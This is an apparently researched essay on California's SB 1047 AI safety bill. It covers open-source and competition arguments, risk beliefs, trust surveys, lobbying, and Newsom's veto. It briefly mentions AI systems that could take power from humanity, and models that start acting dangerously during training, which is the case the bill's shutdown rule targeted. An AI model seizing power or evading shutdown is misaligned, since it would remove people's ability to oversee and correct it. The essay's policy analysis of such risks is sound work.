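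Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez of the University of California, Berkeley, were the first of 228 signatories to *Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, an open letter to Newsom. It warned that the bill would stifle open-source AI and have "a downstream chilling effect not only on AI investment and expansion" but on small businesses. Andreessen Horowitz's June letter, which Goldman quoted, contained almost the same sentence. The researchers and the investors were evidently using some of the same campaign text, though the researchers may still have believed it.

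Bengio, who also supported open source, replied that no one can take back a model after its release. Fixing a model later also protects people less than fixing ordinary software does. When a volunteer finds a security hole in Linux, the open-source operating system, its maintainers publish a repair, and most users want to install it. If researchers found that an open model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could fix the next version, but a would-be attacker would keep the old one. Having many users helps to find such a fault but also makes it more likely that one of them will exploit it.

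How much this matters depends on how dangerous the models are, and in 2024 there was little evidence about that. Dahlgren noted that in recent exercises on biological attacks, teams with a language model had done about as well as teams without one. He also noted that people were misusing closed models. But he considered the overall comparison of risks and benefits incomplete.

Zoe Lofgren, in a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats, cited federal advice to monitor open-weight models but not restrict them "at this time". The report containing that advice said it was too difficult to tell whether the models would bring more risks than benefits. Lessig agreed with the advice but said it was not a reason to oppose SB 1047, because the bill did not restrict access to models. That was true of existing models, but a developer that found an unreasonable risk in a new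 covered model could not have released it.

### Competition and open models

Open models also mattered to people who cared more about competition than safety. Training a frontier model costs more than most start-ups can raise, so many adapt a free one. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, a company that releases open models, argued in *California’s AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024) that the bill could suppress releases that researchers and small businesses depended on. A company well below the bill's thresholds could still lose the model it had built its product on.

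Critics thought this would help the largest closed developers. *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), an article from the research company Answer.AI, distinguished releasing a model's weights from deploying the model in a product, and proposed regulating only deployment. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic mostly deploy their models, so rules on release would barely affect them. SB 1047 covered both release and deployment, so those companies would have had to assess their models too. But unlike open developers, they could have watched for misuse and changed their safeguards after launch.

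Lee feared that the market would split into powerful closed models and much weaker open ones. He also acknowledged that the bill might have had little effect, because companies were learning to train good models with less computing power, and the best open models might have stayed under the bill's $100 million training-cost threshold.

Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, spoke at Y Combinator on 25 July, at the same event as Wiener and Ng. Khan (2024), in *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*, said that open-weight models could "liberate start-ups from the arbitrary whims of closed developers". The developer of a closed model can suddenly raise its price, but a start-up with its own copy of a model's weights can keep using that model. Opponents of SB 1047 could use Khan's argument, but she did not mention the bill in her prepared remarks, so they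 could not count her as an ally.

Khan also warned that some companies use openness to attract developers and then close their systems once they dominate the market. Her example was Meta, which the commission had accused in a lawsuit of letting outside developers connect their apps to Facebook and later cutting off those that challenged it. She added that open-weight licences could stop start-ups from competing, and that criminals were already using AI to clone voices and make sexual images of people without their consent.

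Her warning was relevant to opponents' trust in open communities. Ball thought Meta might eventually be the only company releasing large frontier models openly. Thousands of independent developers could examine and improve those models, but Meta alone would decide whether to release the next one. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said openness would keep power from being "concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He also said it had saved Meta billions of dollars. If openness stopped being profitable, Meta could close its models even without SB 1047.

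Critics of Li's essay also pointed to Andreessen Horowitz's investment in her start-up, World Labs, which had raised $230 million, according to Brice (2024) in *‘Godmother of AI’ wants everyone to have a place*. Lovely complained in *With Newsom’s veto, Big Tech beats democracy* that Fortune had not mentioned the investment. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that Li's Stanford institute received money from companies including Google.

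Li does not appear to have answered the criticism publicly. In her essay she said she was "not anti-AI governance" and offered to help Wiener write a better law. Marcus told her he was sure she had argued in good faith. The bill would have covered World Labs only if the company had spent more than $100 million on computing for a single model, over two-fifths of the money it had raised, or more than $10 million on fine-tuning someone else's covered model.

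## Do beliefs about AI risk explain the split better than trust does?

Supporters of SB 1047 may have thought AI more dangerous than its opponents did. On this account, their arguments about state agencies, companies and open-source developers mostly followed from that disagreement. Someone who expects a catastrophe within a few years will put up with a clumsy regulator, while someone who finds the idea fanciful has little reason to accept even a careful one.

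Several people who followed the fight closely attributed it at least partly to differing beliefs about AI risk. On a podcast recorded after the veto, Dean Ball said that "a substantial part" of the divide, though not all of it, came down to how people saw AI's future capabilities and risks. His example was Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Ball believed that Hendrycks had publicly put the probability of doom, which Ball took to mean billions of deaths within five to ten years, at 80 percent. Alan Rozenshtein, the host and a law professor at the University of Minnesota, put his own figure at perhaps 5 percent.

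Kohler and Klaus wrote in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (2024) that both sides generally wanted innovation and safety, "differing on the likelihood and imminence of various harms". They asked opponents of future bills to say how severe, likely and imminent they expected harm to be, and supporters to say how far they would go in restricting models. But only one of the objections they listed, that the bill rested on "alarmist fantasies", was about how likely a catastrophe was. The others included damage to open models and intrusion on the federal government's role.

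### Where the risk explanation works

Parts of the bill make sense only to people who take extreme risks seriously. Ball said the shutdown requirement was mainly meant for a model that starts to act dangerously while its developer is still training it. A legislator who thought this could not happen would have seen a burden with no benefit. Kevin Frazier said on the same podcast that the people who first brought the issue to Wiener were much more concerned with existential risk than most others in the debate.

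The three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award also fit the pattern. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the extinction statement in May 2023 and supported the bill in 2024. Yann LeCun did not sign it, as DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported, and he opposed the bill. Their expertise was similar, so it can't explain the difference, but their jobs might. LeCun worked for Meta, while Bengio was a university professor and Hinton an emeritus professor.

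Ball's debate with Nathan Calvin in the bill's early months is better evidence, because the two men agreed about so much that their general attitudes to government would not have predicted which of them supported the bill. Calvin was a lawyer for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Examining SB 1047, California's Proposed AI Legislation*, he called himself very critical of unnecessary regulation and bureaucracy, and said he used GPT-4 every day. Ball said he was "not opposed to a vigorous government role".

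Calvin and Ball disagreed about how dangerous AI was and when to regulate it. Calvin worried about a model that could take power away from humanity, and increasingly about people using models for biological attacks or attacks on critical infrastructure. He thought California should start that year because AI was improving exponentially and legislation was slow. Ball replied that AI had not yet had its Chernobyl. He thought the government had in effect outlawed nuclear power after major accidents, and he wanted at least one concrete disaster before it did the same to AI.

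But they also disagreed about institutions. Calvin said that commercial pressure to release models quickly made voluntary testing inadequate. Ball predicted that industries threatened by AI would use a central regulator against it. He pointed out that the United States has no department of electricity or of the internet, and wanted each existing agency to deal with AI in its own field. The debate shows that a general wariness of government didn't decide people's positions on the bill, but it doesn't show how much of Ball's opposition came from doubts about the danger and how much from doubts about this kind of regulator.

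Frazier called SB 1047 a "litmus test", meaning that people in the AI safety community accepted the bill's supporters as members and were cooler towards its opponents. This suggests that people who feared AI supported the bill. But some may have supported it partly to keep their standing in the community, or some opponents may have stopped identifying with the community because of its reaction. People's allegiances and their positions on the bill may therefore have influenced each other.

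### Sorting people by belief and position

If risk estimates alone had determined people's positions on the bill, everyone who thought the danger was serious would have supported it and everyone else would have opposed it. The table below shows whether this holds for some of the most prominent participants. The upper row lists people who signed the extinction statement or said publicly, no later than the week after the veto, that AI posed a serious risk of catastrophe. The lower row lists people and groups who did neither, which doesn't prove they thought the risk was small.

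| Risk belief | For the bill | Against the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the extinction statement or acknowledged a serious risk | Geoffrey Hinton; Yoshua Bengio; Stuart Russell; Lawrence Lessig; Dan Hendrycks; Nathan Calvin; Dario Amodei, with reservations, from August | In their own names: Dean Ball; Alan Rozenshtein. Through their companies: Sam Altman (OpenAI); Demis Hassabis (Google) |
| Neither | Economic Security California Action; some actors, by Ball's account | Yann LeCun |

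The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Altman and Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, among the signatories. Amodei is on the list published with the center's *Statement on AI Risk*. The Decoder reported that Russell had signed, as had executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but none from Meta. Lessig is in the upper row because he signed the professors' letter of August 2024, and Hendrycks is there because his center organised the statement.

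The rule probably leaves out many opponents who belong in the bottom right cell. People who think a danger is remote have little reason to say so publicly, and Kohler and Klaus didn't name the opponents who talked of fantasies. The risk explanation therefore probably fits more opponents than the one named in that cell.

The four opponents in the upper row are harder to explain by beliefs about risk alone, though Altman and Hassabis are weak examples. Companies may oppose bills for reasons their leaders don't share, so Google's position doesn't show what Hassabis thought of SB 1047. Altman was more clearly responsible for OpenAI's position because he was its chief executive, but Jason Kwon signed the company's letter. Employees could also disagree with their companies, as those who signed the September letter did.

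Ball and Rozenshtein spoke only for themselves. In Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?*, written the day after the veto, Ball said that serious concerns about AI's trajectory were legitimate and that no one should assume all would go well by default. He then asked whether government involvement "helps or hurts", a question about institutions. On the podcast he agreed that the risks were serious and said he wanted more transparency from AI companies before any pre-emptive regulation.

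A defender of the risk explanation could reply that Ball still thought the danger was some way off. A risk estimate includes how soon harm might come, and in August he had written that he didn't think models were yet dangerous enough to justify the bill. The coding rule misses such differences because the extinction statement gives no probability or date, so two people could sign it with very different estimates.

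This reply fails in Anthropic's case, because the company thought the danger was near both when it opposed the July draft and when it cautiously approved the amended bill. The difference was how much discretion the bill gave officials. In the table, Amodei would have changed columns but stayed in the upper row.

The supporters in the lower row are uncertain cases, because the director of Economic Security California Action also spoke of preventing serious harm, and Ball is the only source for the actors.

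A post that Ball quoted is some further evidence that safety advocates expected their allies to have other motives. In it, Rob Wiblin, a host of the *80,000 Hours* podcast, which has links to effective altruism, asked whether people worried about existential risk should now join a "popular front" for a bigger bill that also covered disinformation and the concerns of unions and actors. Ball urged them not to, because he thought the AI safety movement was generally optimistic about technology and would lose that optimism by joining people who simply disliked AI.

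One reliable name in the upper right cell shows that people who believed in serious risk did not always support the bill. The table cannot show how common each combination was, because it includes only prominent people who left a record. It also leaves out trust. Calvin doesn't fit the trust explanation well, because he was wary of bureaucracy but still helped write a bill that would have created a new state office.

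### Why a 5 percent estimate can go with opposition

Rozenshtein said that even a 5 percent chance of doom was "still a big problem". A simple calculation shows why a number like that doesn't settle whether to support a law. Someone who weighed only expected benefits and costs would support it if

p × L × r > C

where p is the probability of catastrophe without the law, L is the loss if it happens, r is the share of the risk that the law would remove, and C is the cost of the law, including any damage done by a regulator that overreaches.

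Suppose that doom means the death of all 8 billion people, and that the law would remove 1 percent of the risk, a figure invented for this example. At Rozenshtein's 5 percent probability of doom, the law would save 4 million lives on average (0.05 × 8 billion × 0.01). At the 80 percent that Ball attributed to Hendrycks, it would save 64 million. The costs of audits and paperwork would be small compared with either benefit. At a probability of one in a million, the law would save 80 lives on average, and opponents could reasonably argue that the costs were greater.

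Disagreement about risk can explain why someone who put the chance of catastrophe near zero opposed the bill. It is much less able to explain a split between people who put that chance at 5 percent and people who put it at 80 percent, because even a 5 percent chance of an enormous loss is a large expected loss. Few people reason by multiplying probabilities and losses, and many philosophers distrust the method, but it does show that an opponent who put the chance at 5 percent needs a further reason, about either the law's effectiveness or its costs.

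Rozenshtein gave a reason of this kind. His main worry was that the bill would effectively ban the most advanced open models, and he admitted he liked open-source AI almost on "ideological grounds". He and Ball had also argued in a Lawfare article in June that the bill had national security implications. On the podcast, he accepted Frazier's description of them as people who wanted Congress to act instead.

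Ball's objection was partly that r might be zero or even negative. He told The Cognitive Revolution that this sort of regulation creates a false sense of security and that slowing AI could itself be dangerous. Only some of this was distrust of regulators. He also doubted that the Chinese Communist Party would care whether it qualified for an exemption under Californian law, which would be a problem even if California's officials were wise and honest. An opponent could accept that AI was dangerous, trust the officials and still reject the bill because they thought it would not work.

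### Financial interests

Financial interest is a third possible explanation. OpenAI, Google and Meta expected the bill to impose duties on them, and the venture capitalists who opposed it had invested in AI companies. A company's leaders can sincerely fear a catastrophe and still oppose such a bill, because their company would pay for protection that everyone would share. This would explain the positions of Altman and Hassabis without reference to trust.

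Interests predict Anthropic's position less well. It faced the same duties as its rivals but came to view the bill more favourably. Interests could still explain this if the amendments had cut its costs and the duties would have been cheaper for a company that already had a detailed safety policy. But OpenAI and Google had also promised to publish safety plans.

Musk is another difficult case, because his company xAI was developing advanced models. On the podcast, Rozenshtein jokingly asked whether Musk was still "grumpy" with OpenAI, which he had co-founded, and Ball said that was definitely part of it. Neither offered evidence of Musk's motives. Even if Musk wanted to hurt a rival, the bill he supported could also have applied to xAI.

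Some opponents had no models for the bill to regulate. Chamber of Progress, a trade group that opposed the bill, listed among the other opponents the Association of National Advertisers; the Civil Justice Association of California, a business-backed group that campaigns to limit lawsuits; and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Chamber of Progress had reason to make the opposition look broad. Advertisers may have worried about the price or availability of the models they used. The other two groups had long opposed new liability or regulation in many industries, so a general distrust of courts and regulators probably explains their position better than compliance costs or a view about AI.

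Supporters had interests too, such as the performers' jobs and, until he gave them away, Hendrycks's shares in an AI company. Financial interests explain the positions of organisations better than those of individuals, and they explain least well why 37 employees publicly contradicted their companies.

Frazier worried that companies' interests had too much influence on how people judged the bill. He said that if laws were judged by whether AI companies liked them, the companies would always find a reason to oppose them.

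### What surveys found

Surveys can compare people who see equal danger in AI but differ in how much they trust institutions. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative survey of 1,099 American adults from May to July 2023, before SB 1047 existed. They measured perceived risk by averaging people's agreement with four statements, including that AI was likely to cause human extinction. They tested whether trust and perceived risk predicted support for slowing AI development and for banning things such as AI smarter than humans.

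The table gives the results with and without perceived risk in the model. A coefficient of 0.16 means that people who scored one standard deviation higher on that kind of trust scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on support, after allowing for the other factors in the model, including age, gender, income and politics.

| Predictor | Slowing AI, risk left out | Slowing AI, risk included | Bans, risk left out | Bans, risk included |
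|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.27 | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI technologies | −0.37 | −0.18 | −0.39 | −0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |
| Variation in support explained | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Trust in government still predicted support among people who perceived the same level of risk, so it did not merely reflect fear. But perceived risk was three to five times as strong a predictor. On its own, it would explain about 36 percent of the variation in support for slowing AI (a correlation of 0.60) and 41 percent for bans (0.64). Adding all three kinds of trust and the demographic factors raised this only to 46 percent.

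The effect of trust in government also depended on how Bullock and colleagues measured it. Two of the three questions in their index were about whether governments had the power to regulate AI, which is closer to belief in their capacity than to willingness to rely on their judgement. When the researchers used only the question about trust, the coefficient fell to 0.08 for both policies.

Before any adjustment, people who trusted governments more on that question were less likely to support slowing AI (a correlation of −0.28). They also tended to trust AI companies and to see less risk. Trust in government went with support for regulation only in comparisons between people who were alike in those other respects.

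Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a larger and more recent survey of 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, conducted in December 2025. Respondents rated whether AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7. Other things being equal, people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulation than those who saw it as a low risk. Trust in government, trust in technology firms and political ideology were not significant predictors.

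Lundgren and Tallberg also ran an experiment that compared what people wanted rules to achieve with who they wanted to write them. Respondents chose between pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal was randomly assigned an aim (safety or innovation), a source (government authorities or technology firms) and a scope (national or international). People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation, about four times the difference between government and company rules. People who saw AI as risky preferred safety more strongly.

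The surveys may have reached different results on trust in government because they asked different questions. Lundgren and Tallberg asked about confidence in government in general, and about regulation without naming a regulator or a policy. Bullock and colleagues asked about trust in governments as part of the AI system, and about policies that would stop or slow companies. SB 1047 was more specific than either survey's questions, and it named offices and powers that people could object to. Trust may have mattered more to opinions of the bill than to opinions of regulation in general, but the polls on the bill did not report whether it did.

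Trust may also have mattered more among the people who fought over the bill than among the public. In the seven-country experiment, respondents with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs put less weight than others on safety over innovation, and more on having the government write the rules. But that group is far broader than the researchers, investors and legislators who argued about SB 1047.

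None of these surveys can show whether trust shapes people's view of the risk or the reverse. In the 2023 data, controlling for perceived risk roughly halved the effect of trust in AI companies on support for slowing AI and removed its effect on support for bans. If people who trust companies see AI as safer for that reason, controlling for risk hides part of trust's influence. Bullock and colleagues suggested that trust in the private sector may matter most through its effect on perceived risk. But fear of AI could also make people distrust the companies that build it, in which case the smaller estimates would be closer to the truth. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) used a Bayesian network, a map of which answers depend statistically on which others, and concluded that support for regulation rested on trust, perceived risk and the credibility of institutions together.

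The same problem affected experts. Ball said the argument over SB 1047 was about where AI's capabilities were heading, and that people at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Meta knew far more about this than he did. But some employees warned of severe risks while their companies opposed the bill, so an outsider's estimate of the danger depended partly on which insiders they believed.

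## Why did Newsom veto the bill?

In his veto message, Governor Newsom agreed with much of Wiener's case for SB 1047. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, that companies must adopt safety protocols, and that the state needed clear and enforceable penalties for "bad actors". He also disagreed with one of OpenAI's main arguments, that California had no role in regulating AI's risks to national security. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

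Newsom objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, and that it lacked a basis in evidence. Many supporters did not believe these were his real reasons, but his arguments could be right even if he had other motives.

### Size as a measure of danger

Newsom wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the models the bill covered. This is possible, since a developer could train a model only on biological data for far less than $100 million, and it might still help someone design a pathogen. The amount of computing used to train a model is only a rough guide to what it can do.

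Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, went through Newsom's veto message line by line on his blog, thezvi. He also collected reactions, including a post in which Ashwinee Panda called Newsom's remark about small models "remarkably prescient". Panda expected dangerous capabilities to appear in small models as more people adopted distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one.

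Suppose one company spends $160 million on a covered model, and another spends $5 million training a small model to reproduce its answers. SB 1047 would probably not have covered the small model. It would have cost too little to qualify on its own, and it would not have counted as a derivative because it was not a copy of the large one.

Even so, the bill would have given some protection in this case, because the large model had to exist first. Its developer would have had to test it for dangerous capabilities, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk. A size threshold makes sense if new dangers appear first in the most expensive models and reach cheaper ones later. It works less well for a specialised model that wasn't trained to imitate a larger one.

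Newsom also wrote that regulation must keep pace with the technology. SB 1047 only partly allowed for this, because officials could have updated the computing threshold but not the cost threshold. If cheap models had become dangerous, legislators would have had to amend the law to cover them.

His claim that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" is harder to support, though Dean Ball had given the same warning months earlier. A law on large models would make small ones more dangerous only if it changed someone's behaviour, for example if legislators thought they had dealt with the problem and neglected small models, or if developers kept their models just below the threshold. Newsom gave no evidence that either would happen, and any law that deals with part of a problem carries the same risk, including the AI laws he had just signed. Michael Cohen, in another post that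 Mowshowitz quoted, pointed out that the state could have started with large models and extended the rules later.

The cost threshold had a second purpose, which Newsom did not discuss. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, said the exemption for small models was meant as a proxy for exempting small companies. A company that could spend $100 million on computing could probably afford an auditor. The journalist Kelsey Piper likewise defended a separate rule for the most expensive models, partly because it helped start-ups enter the market. A threshold that tracked danger perfectly would have covered some small developers, and Newsom did not explain how he would protect them from the costs that opponents had warned about all summer.

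### Rules for uses

Newsom objected that SB 1047 did not account for whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. A news report quoted by Mowshowitz explained that small models sometimes handle electrical grids and medical records, while large ones may do low-risk work such as customer service.

Newsom was right that the bill didn't consider how a model was used. If a hospital used a cheap model that misjudged which patients needed urgent care, SB 1047 would have done nothing about it. Use-based regulation suits that kind of harm because the state knows who runs the hospital and can inspect it.

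Newsom was less accurate in his next claim, that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system carried them out. A shop that used a covered model to answer questions about deliveries would have had no duties under the bill. The developer would have had to test, secure and audit the model however customers used it, so one more trivial use would not have added to the burden.

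Use-based rules also do little about deliberate misuse. One of Astral Codex Ten's anonymous sources charitably interpreted Newsom as wanting to regulate the final application. Under that approach, if OpenAI trained a model and a legal company adapted it for paralegal work, the legal company would bear most of the responsibility for safety. Astral Codex Ten objected that al-Qaeda might adapt one of Meta's models for terrorism, and did not expect the group to comply with Californian regulations. Criminal law can punish terrorists afterwards, but the developer can test the model before they get it.

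Ball welcomed the veto, but he did not want large-scale use-based rules either. Although he had long preferred laws that govern what people do with AI, he warned in Hyperdimensional against requiring paperwork for every "high stakes" use. In American policymaking, he wrote, "high stakes" often means nearly everything valuable, and "critical infrastructure" includes casinos and ballparks. An executive order by Newsom already required companies seeking state contracts to document their uses of generative AI, and Ball feared that governments would extend such demands to the whole economy.

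Mowshowitz, one of the bill's main defenders, and a leading critic of it both thought that Newsom's apparent alternative could do more damage to ordinary users of AI. Mowshowitz expected such rules to burden the small companies and academics whom SB 1047 would have exempted, without stopping anyone from building a dangerous model.

The bills he signed that month show what he had in mind. In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the California Governor's Office said he had signed 17 bills on generative AI in 30 days, although its list contains 18. Most of them deal with a specific use:

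- election advertisements and sexual images made with AI;
- digital copies of performers' voices and likenesses;
- messages to patients about their care;
- health insurers' decisions about treatment.

A court quickly blocked one of the laws, a ban on deepfakes, as unconstitutional, according to Astral Codex Ten.

AB 2013, another bill on the list, doesn't fit this pattern because it regulates developers instead of uses. Starting in January 2026, it requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, with no threshold for size or cost. Mowshowitz noted that it doesn't mention open models, so anyone who releases one to Californians must comply, as must anyone who substantially modifies one. Newsom signed the bill, though publishing a summary is a much lighter duty than SB 1047's.

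### Evidence before regulation

Newsom did not want a law without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI, a phrase his veto message did not define. His office announced the same day that experts would carry out such an analysis of "frontier models and their capabilities and attendant risks", which suggests he meant tracking how quickly models were gaining abilities and which of those abilities were dangerous.

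This is hard to reconcile with his promise not to wait for a catastrophe. A state that acts only on harm it has already seen will act too late to prevent the first AI-assisted pandemic. The two are compatible if tests can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt. For example, researchers could measure whether a model helps people without scientific training complete the steps needed to make a toxin.

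The testing that SB 1047 required would have been a source of the evidence Newsom wanted, but he vetoed the bill. Mowshowitz asked why someone would want to restrict uses of AI models without finding out what the models could do. A defender of the veto could answer that the state could have required the tests without the bill's liability and shutdown rules. Ball similarly proposed that legislators split the bill into smaller ones on audits, whistleblowers and transparency.

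It is also unclear how much danger Newsom saw. In the message, he treated catastrophe as a real possibility. At a conference 12 days earlier, he had said he was weighing which risks were demonstrable and which were hypothetical. He also said he felt a responsibility to address the "more extreme concerns that I think many of us have", as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). Mowshowitz thought Newsom had not accepted the arguments about existential risk. If so, his doubts about the danger may have influenced him more than he admitted in the message.

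### From a "chilling effect" to a bill that did too little

On 17 September, Newsom spoke on stage at Dreamforce, a conference that the software company Salesforce holds in San Francisco. He appeared with Marc Benioff, Salesforce's chief executive and the godfather of Newsom's eldest child. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom worried about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community".

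Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) reported that Newsom feared for the state's competitiveness and that he called some of the other AI bills on his desk "more surgical". The researchers' *Open Letter* asking him for a veto had also warned of a "chilling effect", but the phrase is too common to show that he took it from them.

On 17 September Newsom seemed to think the bill did too much, but on 29 September he complained that it covered too few models. Senator Scott Wiener's office said Newsom had faulted the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far.

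The two complaints can be consistent, because a rule can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Suppose a university releases an open model that cost $120 million to train and turns out to be harmless, while a company uses a $5 million model to control a water treatment plant. SB 1047 would have covered the first but not the second. Someone who preferred "surgical" laws could reasonably object to both results. In his veto message, Newsom also mentioned the risk of "curtailing the very innovation" that benefits the public, so he had not dropped his earlier concern completely.

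But this doesn't explain the change in emphasis. Newsom did not mention open source in his veto message. Someone who mainly feared for small and open-source developers would have welcomed the exemption for cheap models, but Newsom presented it as the bill's central weakness.

Some of Newsom's allies missed the change too. Nancy Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia – not big tech – to dominate", though he had just written that small models might need regulating as much as large ones. Brundage commented that California's Democrats did not seem to be trying very hard to show there was a principle behind the veto.

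Mowshowitz used share prices to test whether the bill threatened the industry. After Newsom's remarks on 17 September, the chance of his signing the bill fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket. The shares of companies such as Nvidia, which makes the chips used to train AI, barely moved then or after the veto. Mowshowitz concluded that investors did not expect the bill to do substantial damage to AI.

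This is decent evidence about the industry as a whole, but it can't show whether Newsom was right to worry about open source. A bill could discourage university researchers and small start-ups without affecting Nvidia's value. The market's response to the veto was also hard to interpret because investors were worried at the time about supplies of the quartz used to make chips.

### What moved the governor?

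Ball was the most prominent person to accept part of the message as sincere. He believed that Newsom wanted to regulate AI further, and cited the 17 bills as evidence, but he did not claim that Newsom would have signed a broader version of SB 1047. His own reason for calling the veto wise was that the bill tried to do too many things at once.

Newsom's record also suggests a sincere, long-standing reluctance to restrict technology. He had twice vetoed bills requiring human operators in driverless trucks, and in a 2013 book he criticised governments for adopting new technology too slowly. But he had also signed a 2022 law on children's online privacy, which a technology trade group sued to block, and a 2024 law restricting "addictive feeds" for minors, which the industry opposed.

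Mowshowitz and Piper thought Newsom's complaint that the bill left out small models was a pretext. Mowshowitz argued that a lower threshold would have made Newsom less likely to sign the bill, so the high threshold could not have been his reason for rejecting it. Piper doubted that anyone in California believed the bill's narrowness was the real reason. She said Newsom was in the pocket of lobbyists and would have vetoed a more comprehensive bill too.

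Wiener gave some support to the idea that Newsom's stated reason was a pretext. He told KQED's *California Blinks* that the governor's office had not engaged with his office as the bill moved through the legislature. If Newsom had wanted the bill to cover small models, he could have asked for that. And the plans he announced on the day of the veto were to study frontier models, not small ones.

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which the California Governor's Office (2025) described as placing guardrails on "the development of frontier artificial intelligence models". This was much closer to SB 1047's approach than to regulating AI by how it is used. He may have changed his mind on expert advice, but it is hard to believe that he objected in principle to regulating frontier developers in 2024.

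Even if Newsom's stated reason was a pretext, his real one could have been respectable. Mowshowitz listed three possibilities: Newsom feared for the industry, lobbyists persuaded him, or he was protecting his presidential ambitions. Newsom had openly raised the first concern at Dreamforce.

### Lobbying and donations

*California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) described an intense campaign by the technology industry. The public record of that campaign includes letters to Newsom opposing the bill from the NVCA, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and eight members of Congress. The Los Angeles Times reported that Google and Facebook together spent nearly $800,000 lobbying the state from January to June 2024, though this also covered dozens of other policies.

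The private side of the campaign is less certain. White and Korte (2024), in Politico's *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, named the investors Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway among the bill's influential opponents. They reported that opponents had hired leading lobbying firms, including some whose principals had ties to Newsom. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece, said that Andreessen Horowitz had hired Jason Kinney, whom it called a confidant of the governor, and that Conway had reportedly lobbied hard against the bill.

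Conway's influence is the most discussed and the hardest to measure. He was among more than half a dozen technology executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. Astral Codex Ten put Conway's donation at $200,000 and suggested that Newsom owed him favours. But Conway gave the money about three years before the veto, and White and Korte reported that he had supported Wiener too. Capitol Weekly described Conway as someone Newsom listens to on technology, but said it did not know what effect he had on bills.

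Newsom gave the best evidence that personal appeals mattered. He told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this one, the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. He also described listening backstage at Dreamforce as two AI leaders argued over whether he should sign it. He may have been joking about the calls, and supporters could reach him too. KQED reported heavy lobbying by industry insiders on both sides and by Hollywood celebrities.

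Newsom could also have listened to the industry to protect public revenue. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told Politico that Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill opposed by the industry behind the largest swings in the state's income tax revenue. That money helps pay for schools and health care, so a governor who protects it may be serving residents as well as donors, although he could be wrong that the bill endangered it.

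Newsom's office rejected the idea that he had sided with the industry. His spokesman, Bob Salladay, said the governor did not see technology companies as friends or enemies and believed the state could "protect the public and foster innovation at the same time". Todd O'Boyle of the Chamber of Progress said the industry wished Newsom had decided differently on plenty of issues.

Others thought he was looking ahead to a presidential campaign. Catie Stewart, a political consultant who had worked for Wiener, told Politico that angering technology donors would be "a scary thing" for someone considering a run in the next four to eight years. But Kamala Harris was the Democratic candidate in September 2024, so any plans Newsom had were presumably on hold.

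Ambition could also have pushed him towards signing, since 62 percent of voters supported the bill in the poll that Ball had helped to write. Thad Kousser, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, told KQED that Newsom probably also thought about how people would judge him in five or ten years. Ball suspected that Newsom had announced the veto during a San Francisco 49ers game so that fewer people would notice. That fits a politician who knew the decision was unpopular, but Ball's only evidence was the timing.

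| Explanation | Who offered it | On the record | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| He preferred use-based rules | Newsom; Ball, in part | Veto message; the AI bills he signed | That he would have signed a strong bill of that kind |
| His stated reason was a pretext | Mowshowitz; Piper; Astral Codex Ten | His remarks at Dreamforce | That covering small models would not have won his signature |
| Donors, investors and members of Congress pressed him | White and Korte; Transformer; Piper | Letters to him; lobbying totals; donations from 2021 | That the pressure changed his decision |
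| He wanted to run for president | Stewart; Transformer | No document that either cited | That fear of losing donors outweighed the bill's popularity |

These explanations could all be partly true. The record shows that Newsom feared for California's lead in AI and that powerful people encouraged that fear, but not whether he would have vetoed the bill if they hadn't.

### Whose judgement Newsom relied on

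Newsom's stated reasons did not include distrust of regulators, which had driven much of the opposition. He did not criticise the powers of the Attorney General or the Board of Frontier Models. He would have had little reason to distrust the Board, since governors would have appointed most of its members.

Newsom wanted scientists and public agencies to inform the rules. In his veto message, he cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute, which was developing guidance on national security risks, and state agencies that were studying how AI might threaten California's critical infrastructure.

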